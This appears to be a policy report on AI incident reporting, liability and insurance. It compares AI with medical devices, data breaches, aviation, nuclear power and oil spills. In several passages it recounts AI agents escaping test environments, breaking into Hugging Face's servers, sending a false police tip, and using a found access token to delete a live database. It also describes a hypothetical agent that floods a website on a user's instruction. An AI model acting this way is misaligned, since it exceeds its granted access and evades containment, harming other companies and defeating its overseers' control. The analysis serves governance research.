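Manufacturers of medical devices have had to report deaths and serious injuries involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious problems were even less likely to reach it. Hospitals had no federal duty to report at the time, and manufacturers could report only the injuries they knew about.

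Manufacturers file millions of reports, but many arrive late. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) examined about 4.4 million filed between September 2019 and December 2022. They could confirm that 71% arrived within the 30-day limit. About 9% took more than six months, and many others lacked usable dates.

Some reports reached the FDA but not the doctors who could have used them. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the agency had let some manufacturers file summaries that it did not publish. For 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the unpublished one contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon checking the public figures would have concluded that the staplers were far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

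Device reports have led to recalls, and some of those must have prevented injuries. But a database that misses an unknown share of the harm can't show whether the total is falling. If the office that receives California's confidential AI reports doesn't pass on warnings to the people who need them, the reports could go unused for the same reason the stapler reports did.

### Data breaches

The best measurements of the effect of compulsory reporting come from laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data leaks. California's took effect in 2003 and the other states' followed at different times between then and 2018, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not have one yet.

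Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft, which put the figure at 5.7%, describes the method. The researchers counted the identity thefts that victims in each of the 50 states reported to the Federal Trade Commission in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in reports in states that passed a law with the change in other states over the same period, adjusting for population, income, unemployment and other fraud.

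The estimated 6.1% reduction is a share of all identity theft, including thefts that began with a stolen wallet. Companies' breaches caused at most 35% of the known cases, so if breach laws prevented 6.1% of the total, they prevented at least a sixth of the thefts they could have affected. But the draft found no further benefit from stricter laws, and the effect was clearest about a year after a law began. The researchers suggest that people may have become used to the notification letters and stopped responding.

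Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, covered a longer period and examined the laws' provisions separately. The study compared each state's outcomes after adopting a provision with those of a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path beforehand.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | 5.6% fewer |
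| Duty to tell a state regulator | 9.6% fewer |
| Fixed deadline for giving notice | 9.3% fewer |
| Duty to report stolen encrypted data when the thief can unlock it | 11.5% fewer |
| Right of victims to sue | 3.4% fewer |
| No exemption for breaches that the company judges low-risk | 4.9% more |

The figure for regulators is encouraging for AI laws, which mostly require reports to governments. Kesari could not establish why telling a regulator helped, but suggests that regulators can make better use of the information because they have more skill and resources than ordinary consumers. The last row is a reason not to require reports of every incident. People who receive a letter about every trivial leak may ignore the letter about a serious one, though the extra letters may instead have led more victims to report thefts that would have happened anyway. The estimates are averages, and results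 in some states went in the opposite direction.

Other researchers found no benefit. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed notification laws. Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out that breach counts are a poor test, because companies disclose many breaches only once a law forces them to, so the count can rise even if security improves. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no long-term fall in the misuse of data after breaches, which increased disclosure doesn't explain.

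Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured companies' precautions instead of breaches. Old versions of the software that runs websites often contain known weaknesses, and companies that used them were more likely to suffer a breach. Using records on 213,810 companies, the study compared firms based in California with firms elsewhere before and after California's breach disclosure law. The law had a small but real effect on behaviour, leading Californian firms to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, a difference of very roughly ten days.

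Companies may have reacted so little because customers didn't punish them. Home Depot disclosed in 2014 that criminals had stolen the details of 56 million payment cards. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, with 114 that were farther away. If angry customers had switched, the first group should have lost business, but the study found no such loss. Its estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of even 15%, but its estimate for customer visits makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely.

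Breach laws probably reduced harm modestly, more by helping victims protect themselves than by making companies careful. AI reporting laws are poorly suited to helping victims this way, because they mostly don't require developers to tell the victim.

### When a report becomes evidence

Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes in an incident report that colleagues saw agents escape six weeks earlier and that a manager let the test continue. Other developers could learn a great deal from that sentence, but a lawyer suing the company for negligence could also use it. The company's lawyers will therefore want the engineer to leave it out.

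This already happens after data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers have taken charge of the response to cyberattacks, partly because companies can often keep communications with lawyers out of court. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that investigators are often told to avoid phrases such as "these are the best practices in information security", because stating best practice shows how far the company fell short of it. According to the study, these legal concerns significantly weaken companies' ability to learn from attacks and prevent new ones.

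Aviation deals with the conflict by separating the analysis of a crash from the dispute over who should pay. Under the U.S. Code, no part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from that accident. According to the law firm Cranfill Sumner, courts do admit facts that the investigators gathered, such as measurements of the wreckage. The families of dead passengers can still sue the airline, but their lawyers have to use their own experts to prove fault.

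The AI laws have mostly copied the confidentiality of such systems without this protection. SB 53 doesn't bar the attorney general from using an incident report to seek a fine or a plaintiff from using one in court, and it doesn't create an independent investigator. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to add both of these features of aviation to the EU AI Act.

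Congress passed a similar rule for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which keeps companies' reports to the government, and documents created only to prepare them, out of evidence in court. The Act does not protect the underlying logs and messages. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), Schwarcz and colleagues would go further and protect a company's whole response to an attack, but not records of its security beforehand.

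A rule like that would suit the July attack well. OpenAI could have written a frank analysis without a jury seeing it, and Hugging Face could still have demanded the messages from May and early July to show that managers ignored warnings. The aviation model would need one change, though. Everyone knows which airline's plane has crashed, but the victim of a stray agent may not know whose agent it was, so the law should make the developer identify itself to the victim even if it protects the developer's analysis.

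Limiting the use of reports in lawsuits doesn't guarantee that organizations will file them. In 1990 Congress made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and barred most use of those reports in private lawsuits. When the FDA inspected 17 hospitals 25 years later, it found that some had not filed required reports. Staff sometimes didn't know about the requirement, and hospitals had little to gain by reporting.

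Waiving penalties, as the FAA does, is harder to justify for AI developers. ASRS protects individual pilots, who have a strong personal reason to avoid crashes, while an AI company may gain a great deal by putting speed ahead of safety. A waiver could reasonably cover an engineer who reports a mistake, or a company that reports a near miss before anyone is hurt. But a company that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it should lose the waiver.

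### How far the comparison with AI holds

The older systems work best when everyone agrees on what to report. Airlines, for example, can usually tell whether an accident has occurred. For AI, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that regulators and public databases disagree even on whether an event that harmed nobody counts. They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could count as separate incidents or as a single incident caused by a faulty test environment. Legislators can settle such questions by defining what counts as an incident, as aviation regulators did.

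The United States also has no expert investigator for AI comparable to the NTSB, which can demand evidence and brings the manufacturer into the investigation under NTSB direction. The two research groups that examined the July attack saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Congress could create an investigator, but the new agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than the government.

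Detecting incidents is a harder problem. Plane crashes are almost impossible to hide, so the NTSB learns of nearly all of them. But an AI agent can enter a company's computers without the company or the developer noticing. In this respect AI is more like medical devices, where the regulator never learned of many problems. Automated monitoring helps but misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

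SB 53 does little to uncover incidents that developers fail to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also learn from machines that stay much the same for decades. If a valve fails at one reactor, they can check the same valve at every similar plant. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and whatever made the old one go wrong may not exist in the new one.

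In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar failures with different models. All three ran tests in which agents could reach the internet when someone thought they couldn't. If the first company to notice had warned the others, they would have known to check their connections, whichever model they were testing. Reports about containment and monitoring should therefore stay useful for longer than reports about the quirks of one model.

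A regulator would have an advantage in overseeing the largest AI models because so few companies train them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees more than 90 reactors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A small office could get to know each of those companies well, but not the many thousands of businesses that use their models or retrain open-weight ones.

The comparison is therefore strongest for near misses at frontier developers, such as agents that get out of a test environment without doing damage. State laws mostly leave out these events. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them as a normal part of safety work.

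### What AI reporting has produced so far

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the state's Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal where developers and the public can report incidents in confidence. The state lists the office's first yearly report to the legislature as due on 1 January 2027, so the public can't yet judge how well the law is working. The EU's AI Act does not require the European Commission's AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives.

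Volunteers have done most of the reporting so far, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about harm from AI. These databases are useful for finding examples but much less useful for measuring trends, because an increase in reports may reflect more journalists writing about AI. They also can't record an escape that a developer keeps secret.

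The best-documented incidents of 2026 show where the delays arise.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission | Late May | Late May | After the July attack |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's servers | From 11 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

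In the second and third cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed, so a reporting deadline would have saved a few days at most. A duty to report near misses would have helped most in the first case, provided someone at the receiving agency had understood the warning and passed it on.

None of these events clearly met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so California's first yearly report could list no incidents for 2026.

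## Does liability deter damage too large to pay for?

In the earlier example, a developer bought a $40 million containment system because it expected to pay in full for a $10 billion accident. Many companies could not pay that much. They are called judgment-proof because a court can order them to pay but can't collect money they don't have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes a company's behaviour.

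Suppose a developer could raise only $2 billion, even by selling everything it owned. A $10 billion accident would cost it no more than a $2 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $8 billion in damage. Suppose also that containment costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. That is worth $50 million a year to the public, but under strict liability it saves the developer only $10 million a year in expected damages (0.5% of $2 billion), so the developer won't pay for it.

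Negligence gives a poor company a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing at all.

| What the company could pay | Yearly saving from containment under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it buy containment for $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| $6 billion | $30 million | $60 million | Only under negligence |
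| $10 billion or more | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |

The company must be able to pay $8 billion for strict liability to make containment worthwhile, but only $4 billion for negligence to do so. This difference counts against strict liability, but only for precautions that a court can check.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to its victims.

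### Which AI companies could pay

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could pay for a $10 billion accident many times over. But it also had about $800 billion in computing commitments. If a disaster bankrupted the company, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Trout thought many startups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI because its survival depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Trout's valuation of Anthropic, about $60 billion, is now badly out of date.

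The richest developers would be unable to pay in full only once losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's cash would cover about 13% of a $1 trillion disaster. The company warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

In Shavell's model, a company can lose only what it owns today. The owners of a fast-growing company would also lose its future profits if it went bankrupt, which gives them more reason to be careful. Those profits might help little in compensating victims, because the accident could destroy the company's share price just when it needed to raise money to pay them.

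Trout, who works for an insurer of AI companies, concluded that competition distorts the large developers' decisions more than limited assets do. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is only an intuition, but it points to a separate weakness in liability. A company afraid of falling behind its rivals may give little thought to a rare disaster even if it could afford the damages.

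Much smaller losses can exceed what a small company is able to pay. The 15-person firm that retrained an open-weight model had $400,000 in cash and insurance. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $3 million loss, the expected harm would be $3,000 a year, but the firm would expect to pay only $400. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem among startups that sell AI legal help, many of which have little money.

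### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the $2 billion company to insure itself for the full $10 billion. If the insurer can check for containment, the insurer will charge $100 million a year without containment and $50 million with it. The company will then spend $40 million on containment to save $50 million in premiums. The company will also pay for the remaining risk, so it has a reason to run fewer agents.

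If the insurer can't tell whether the company is careful, it must charge the same premium either way. The company then gains nothing from containment, and it no longer stands to lose its own $2 billion. Compulsory insurance could therefore cause more accidents than no insurance. One solution, which Trout attributes to Gabriel Weil, is to start the cover only after the company has used up its own assets.

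Evidence from other industries fits Shavell's distinction. Michigan had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. After the state ended it in the 1990s, tank owners relied on private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. In contrast, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that compulsory car insurance led to more road deaths. Insurers can find out a tank's age and material, but they traditionally could not watch how someone drove.

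An AI developer's containment system is more like the tank, and how closely the developer's engineers read the logs is more like the driving. Insurance might therefore encourage the $40 million precaution but do little to encourage the $20 million one.

Legislators could instead require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the worst accident. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can exclude companies that ought to operate. The $2 billion company could easily pay for the harm it causes, which averages $50 million a year, but a rule requiring $10 billion in assets would shut it out.

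### What insurers offer AI companies

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The clause's definition of generative AI includes systems that write computer code, so the exclusion would probably apply to most agents.

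More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to. W.R. Berkley proposed a very broad exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

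On 10 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's agents first entered Hugging Face's servers, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Some cyber policies may already exclude such attacks. CSIS reports that security officers have advised each other to check how their policies define "user", because a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor might not cover what a stray agent does.

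Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, but the amounts are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million for new AI risks by October 2025, which is 3% of the loss in the example. Semafor reported that Anthropic planned to pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have considered setting up a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it adds to what victims could collect only if it buys cover from other insurers.

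Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault could harm all of them at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford one mistake that caused "1,000 or 10,000 losses". This is a good reason to limit cover for faults in widely used products. It matters less when AI agents escape during testing, because the escape starts at one company, although the agents could still attack many others.

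A few signs suggest that premiums or cover depend on safety. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI. Munich Re tests a customer's model, agrees a target for its accuracy and pays out if the model misses it, but this encourages accuracy more than containment. As LawAI notes, insurers have good reason to monitor their customers and pay for safety research, because they keep the savings when losses fall.

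Insurers can observe much less at frontier developers. Lloyd's underwriters said in a 2025 survey that they based their views on AI mostly on opinion, and that insurers collected little data on how customers used it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate models with restricted access, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

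Cyber insurance suggests that experience alone may not solve this. In a 2025 study that CSIS describes, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and still did little to make companies secure.

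CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents and licensed inspectors whose findings insurers could use. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the government ask insurers to estimate losses from imagined AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Such estimates could show how much cover a disaster would require, though they would be little help in judging how likely one is.

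### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress has dealt with a shortage of insurance before. In 1957 private insurers would not offer enough cover for a serious reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. In 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

Each large nuclear power plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, that provides roughly $16 billion in total, and the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to decide how to compensate victims for any further losses.

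The scheme's insurance also covers the reactor's designers and suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company should pay. After a serious enough accident, the companies give up most of their legal defences, and victims don't have to prove carelessness.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, so the owners lost far more from the damage to their own plant than they would have owed to the neighbours. The risk of such a loss gives reactor owners a strong reason to avoid accidents, regardless of liability law. AI developers may have less of this incentive, because a developer whose agents escape can keep both its model and its computers.

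The act itself gives a single owner a fairly weak reason to take care. The owner could have to contribute up to $166 million, about 1% of the total, whether the accident happens at its own reactor or another company's. But sharing the cost gives owners a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the industry's inspection body began rating plants, and the owners' mutual insurer has used those ratings to help set premiums.

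No American reactor accident since 1979 has come close to using up the insurance required by the Price-Anderson Act. Researchers cannot tell how much the act contributed to this record, because federal regulators have licensed and inspected commercial reactors since the industry began, so liability has never operated alone.

The act's cap could also prove far too low. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster of 2011 has passed ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion. Japanese law didn't limit what the plant's owner, Tepco, had to pay, but Tepco didn't have the money, so the government had to finance the payments.

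In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure against them. Five frontier developers could match the nuclear scheme's $16 billion by promising a little over $3 billion each, which the richest could afford.

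CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily. Officials know where every reactor is, and a nuclear accident has a single source and place, while a faulty model could cause losses across thousands of businesses. The scheme would better suit an escape like OpenAI's, provided someone could trace the agents to their developer. In the later paper, Trout favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialist mutual insurer that the developers own. This insurer could inspect a few companies closely, and each member would have a reason to support strict inspections of its rivals.

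### The Oil Pollution Act

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the owners and operators of ships and oil facilities strictly liable for cleaning up spills and for many of the resulting losses. Most large ships must carry a certificate proving that they can pay up to their liability limit, usually through an insurer or guarantor. A public fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, can pay when the company responsible can't or when losses exceed the limit.

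Under limits set in 2023, the owner of a large double-hulled tanker is liable for up to $2,500 per gross ton for a spill, or $400 million for a tanker of 160,000 gross tons. The company responsible for an offshore oil facility must pay all cleanup costs plus up to about $168 million in damages. Neither limit applies if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule that contributed to the spill.

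The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010 exposed a weakness in these requirements. The limit on damages for an offshore facility was then $75 million, and regulators could not require an operator to prove it could pay more than $150 million. BP chose not to rely on the limit and eventually spent more than $60 billion on the disaster. It could afford this because it was one of the world's largest oil companies, but a smaller operator might have left many victims uncompensated.

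Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The law changed liability, but it also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out older ships. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) estimated that double hulls reduced the average size of tanker spills by 62%. Spills were also already becoming rarer worldwide. ITOPF, the tanker industry's pollution adviser, counted about 25 large spills a year in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s and two in the 2010s.

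Some companies avoided the new liability. Shell, for example, announced in 1990 that its own tankers would stop delivering to most American ports. Spills could have become more likely if less careful companies had taken over the trade, which is why the certificates matter.

### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil proposes punitive damages after small accidents to restore the missing incentive. Suppose the fault that could cause the $2 billion company's disaster also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million accident. The company ignores $80 million a year of expected harm (a 1% chance of $8 billion in damage it couldn't pay for). To make up for this, a court would add $800 million to the award after each small accident ($80 million divided by 10%).

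The company would then expect to pay $82 million a year for small accidents and $20 million a year for the disaster, or $102 million in total. If containment halved both risks, it would save $51 million a year, so the company would buy it.

This works only if small accidents are frequent enough. If the yearly chance of one were 2%, the extra award would have to be $4 billion, which the company couldn't pay either.

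The constitutional obstacles are considerable. An award of $800 million would be 40 times the compensation, well above the ratio that the Supreme Court usually accepts. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court did uphold $10 million in punitive damages and $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case. Weil's awards would depend mostly on injuries to such people that had not happened yet. Congress could change the ordinary rules on punitive damages, but not these limits.

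*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards would send developers a "noisy signal". It proposes that the government insure developers against losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to its risk. Officials would be as unsure as a jury about the odds of such losses, but they could use one method for every company and revise it each year.

### Making owners and directors pay

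A rich company can make part of its business judgment-proof by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Some companies seem to have done this. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) linked growing liability for long-term hazards to a rise of roughly 20% in the number of small American companies between 1967 and 1980.

Courts can make a parent company pay for damage done by its subsidiary, but they rarely do. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or misused the subsidiary's separate legal status. A statute could make a parent liable whenever its subsidiary trains or tests frontier models, which would remove much of the benefit of doing that work through a subsidiary.

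Congress could go further and make investors liable. Until 1931, California held shareholders liable for their share of a company's unpaid debts. Shavell thinks making other people liable reduces risk if they have money to lose and can influence the company. A technology company with a large stake in an AI developer might meet both conditions, but a pensioner with ten shares has no influence over how the developer runs its tests.

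Personal liability for directors is more targeted, though insurance often weakens it. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the families. Insurance can't cover a prison sentence, so the criminal penalties in the Hawley–Murphy bill would be harder to avoid. Shavell accepts that the threat of prison can deter people when the loss of a company's assets wouldn't, but notes that imprisonment is costly for society.

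### Requiring the precaution

Safety regulation does not depend on what a company could pay after an accident. A regulator could require the $40 million containment system and check that it works. The $2 billion company would have to install it or stop running the agents.

Shavell identifies two limits to regulation. The regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may run too many agents. These limits are reasons to combine regulation with liability for losses that companies can cover, but they don't justify relying on damages for disasters that no company could pay for. The Oil Pollution Act removes its limit on liability when a violation of a safety rule contributes to a spill. Congress could do the same for AI, so that a developer that skipped a required containment test before its agents escaped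 would lose any cap on its liability.

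## Who should answer for an agent's action: developer, deployer or user?

Damages can make a company careful only if the law holds the right company liable. The developer, the deployer and the user who gave the instruction may all have shaped what an agent did. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Eastland, considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

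The agent can't answer for itself. It owns nothing, and Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that fines and prison are unlikely to deter software that doesn't value money or freedom. Some scholars would make agents legal persons, as companies are. Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), replies that companies and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom courts can find, question and replace.

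Ayres and Balkin (2024) also argue, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, that courts should judge the people and companies using an AI program by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, because the program doesn't have intentions as humans do. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

### Three cases

The July attack is the simplest case, because OpenAI filled all three roles.

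Now suppose a retailer pays for an agent that runs on the developer's servers, and tells it to match the retailer's orders to a supplier's stock list. The agent gets an error message, finds an administrator's password for the supplier's system in an old email, logs in and deletes thousands of records that it takes for duplicates. The supplier loses $2 million.

Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

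Finally, suppose a café owner wonders whether the booking site she uses can handle a busy night. On a Friday evening, she tells an agent to send the site as much traffic as it can. Another company owns the site and never agreed to a test, so the agent's model should refuse. Instead it complies, the site crashes, and the company spends $300,000 on repairs.

### Control: the employer and the employee

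An employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a dry dock, and the ship slid off its blocks. The government had to pay for the damage, even though nobody had ordered the sailor to do this, because such behaviour was a normal risk of running ships with crews. By the same reasoning, the retailer would pay for harm done by an agent that used the wrong password while doing its job.

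But it is less clear who employs an agent. The 1946 British case *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* is closer to the retailer's position. A harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to another firm, and the driver injured someone. The judges held the board liable because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. The retailer likewise chose the task, while the developer's training shaped how the agent did it. Unlike the firm that hired the crane, the retailer could have limited which systems and passwords the agent could use.

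Human employees also have reason to refuse a bad order, since they can lose their jobs or go to prison for following it. A technician might well have said no if the café owner had asked them to flood someone else's website. Only the developer's training and filters can make an agent refuse.

Kolt warns that if a company is liable only for agents it closely controls, it can avoid liability by letting them run unsupervised. Courts can prevent this by asking who had the power to control the agent, whether or not they used it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a deployer probably has control if it can configure, constrain and terminate the agent. The retailer had control by that test, but so did the developer, which could change the model or switch it off.

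### Foresight: the owner and the animal

Under the traditional rule, the owner of a dog is strictly liable for a bite only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous. Many American states have since made owners pay for the first bite too.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a "canine agentic framework" by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. It sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency-room patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of people have copied is a fox, which society mostly tolerates. A dangerous system that nobody answers for is a wolf, which medieval communities killed. Farrar presents the July attack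 as a version of the wolf problem, but the agents were closer to escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI owned them and was running them on its own computers.

The comparison with dogs is also weak because copies of a model share many of the same tendencies, whereas one dog's bite is a warning only about that dog. If one copy uses a password it happens to find, everyone who runs the model has reason to worry, but they may not hear about it. The retailer usually knows only about its own incidents, while the developer may learn of incidents from all its customers. The developer can also retrain the model, but a breeder can do little about a dog it has sold.

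*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users often can't predict an agent's decisions, because it may make hundreds after a single instruction, though negligence claims against users should get easier as the risks become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. The second view is closer to how negligence law usually works. After the incidents of 2026, a retailer could hardly claim it couldn't foresee an agent using access nobody meant it to have, even if nobody could have predicted which email the agent would open.

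Foresight will therefore become less useful for choosing between defendants, because every well-publicised incident puts developers, deployers and users on notice together.

### Cheap prevention: the manufacturer and the product

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. This is one justification for product liability, since a manufacturer can fix a design once for every buyer.

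Ayres and Balkin think a model's designer should be judged much like the maker of a product. The designer of a model that might defame people would have a duty to choose training data carefully, test for risks, install filters and keep the system up to date. A warning would not excuse a careless design, and the designer would also answer for foreseeable misuse. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third hosts it, each would owe a duty that fits its role.

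The cheapest precaution can depend on how many businesses use the agent. Suppose the retailer could have prevented the accident by spending $500 to limit the agent's access, while the developer would have had to spend $5 million to train the model not to use passwords nobody gave it. Limiting access is far cheaper for one retailer, but doing it at 100,000 businesses would cost $50 million, so training would be the better choice if it worked equally well.

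Only the deployer can take certain precautions, because the developer can't know what is in the retailer's old emails. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) sensibly holds the developer responsible for the agent's design, defects and stated limits, and the deployer responsible for the agent's tasks, its access and the people watching it.

An agent's behaviour varies more than a toaster's because it depends on the agent's instructions and on what it finds, so a court may struggle to say whether one bad act in a million tasks shows a defect. But the developer of a hosted model can monitor and change it after the sale, which is a reason to expect more of the developer than of a toaster manufacturer. Kolt warns against holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, because rich developers might then leave specialised agents to companies that would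 make them less safely.

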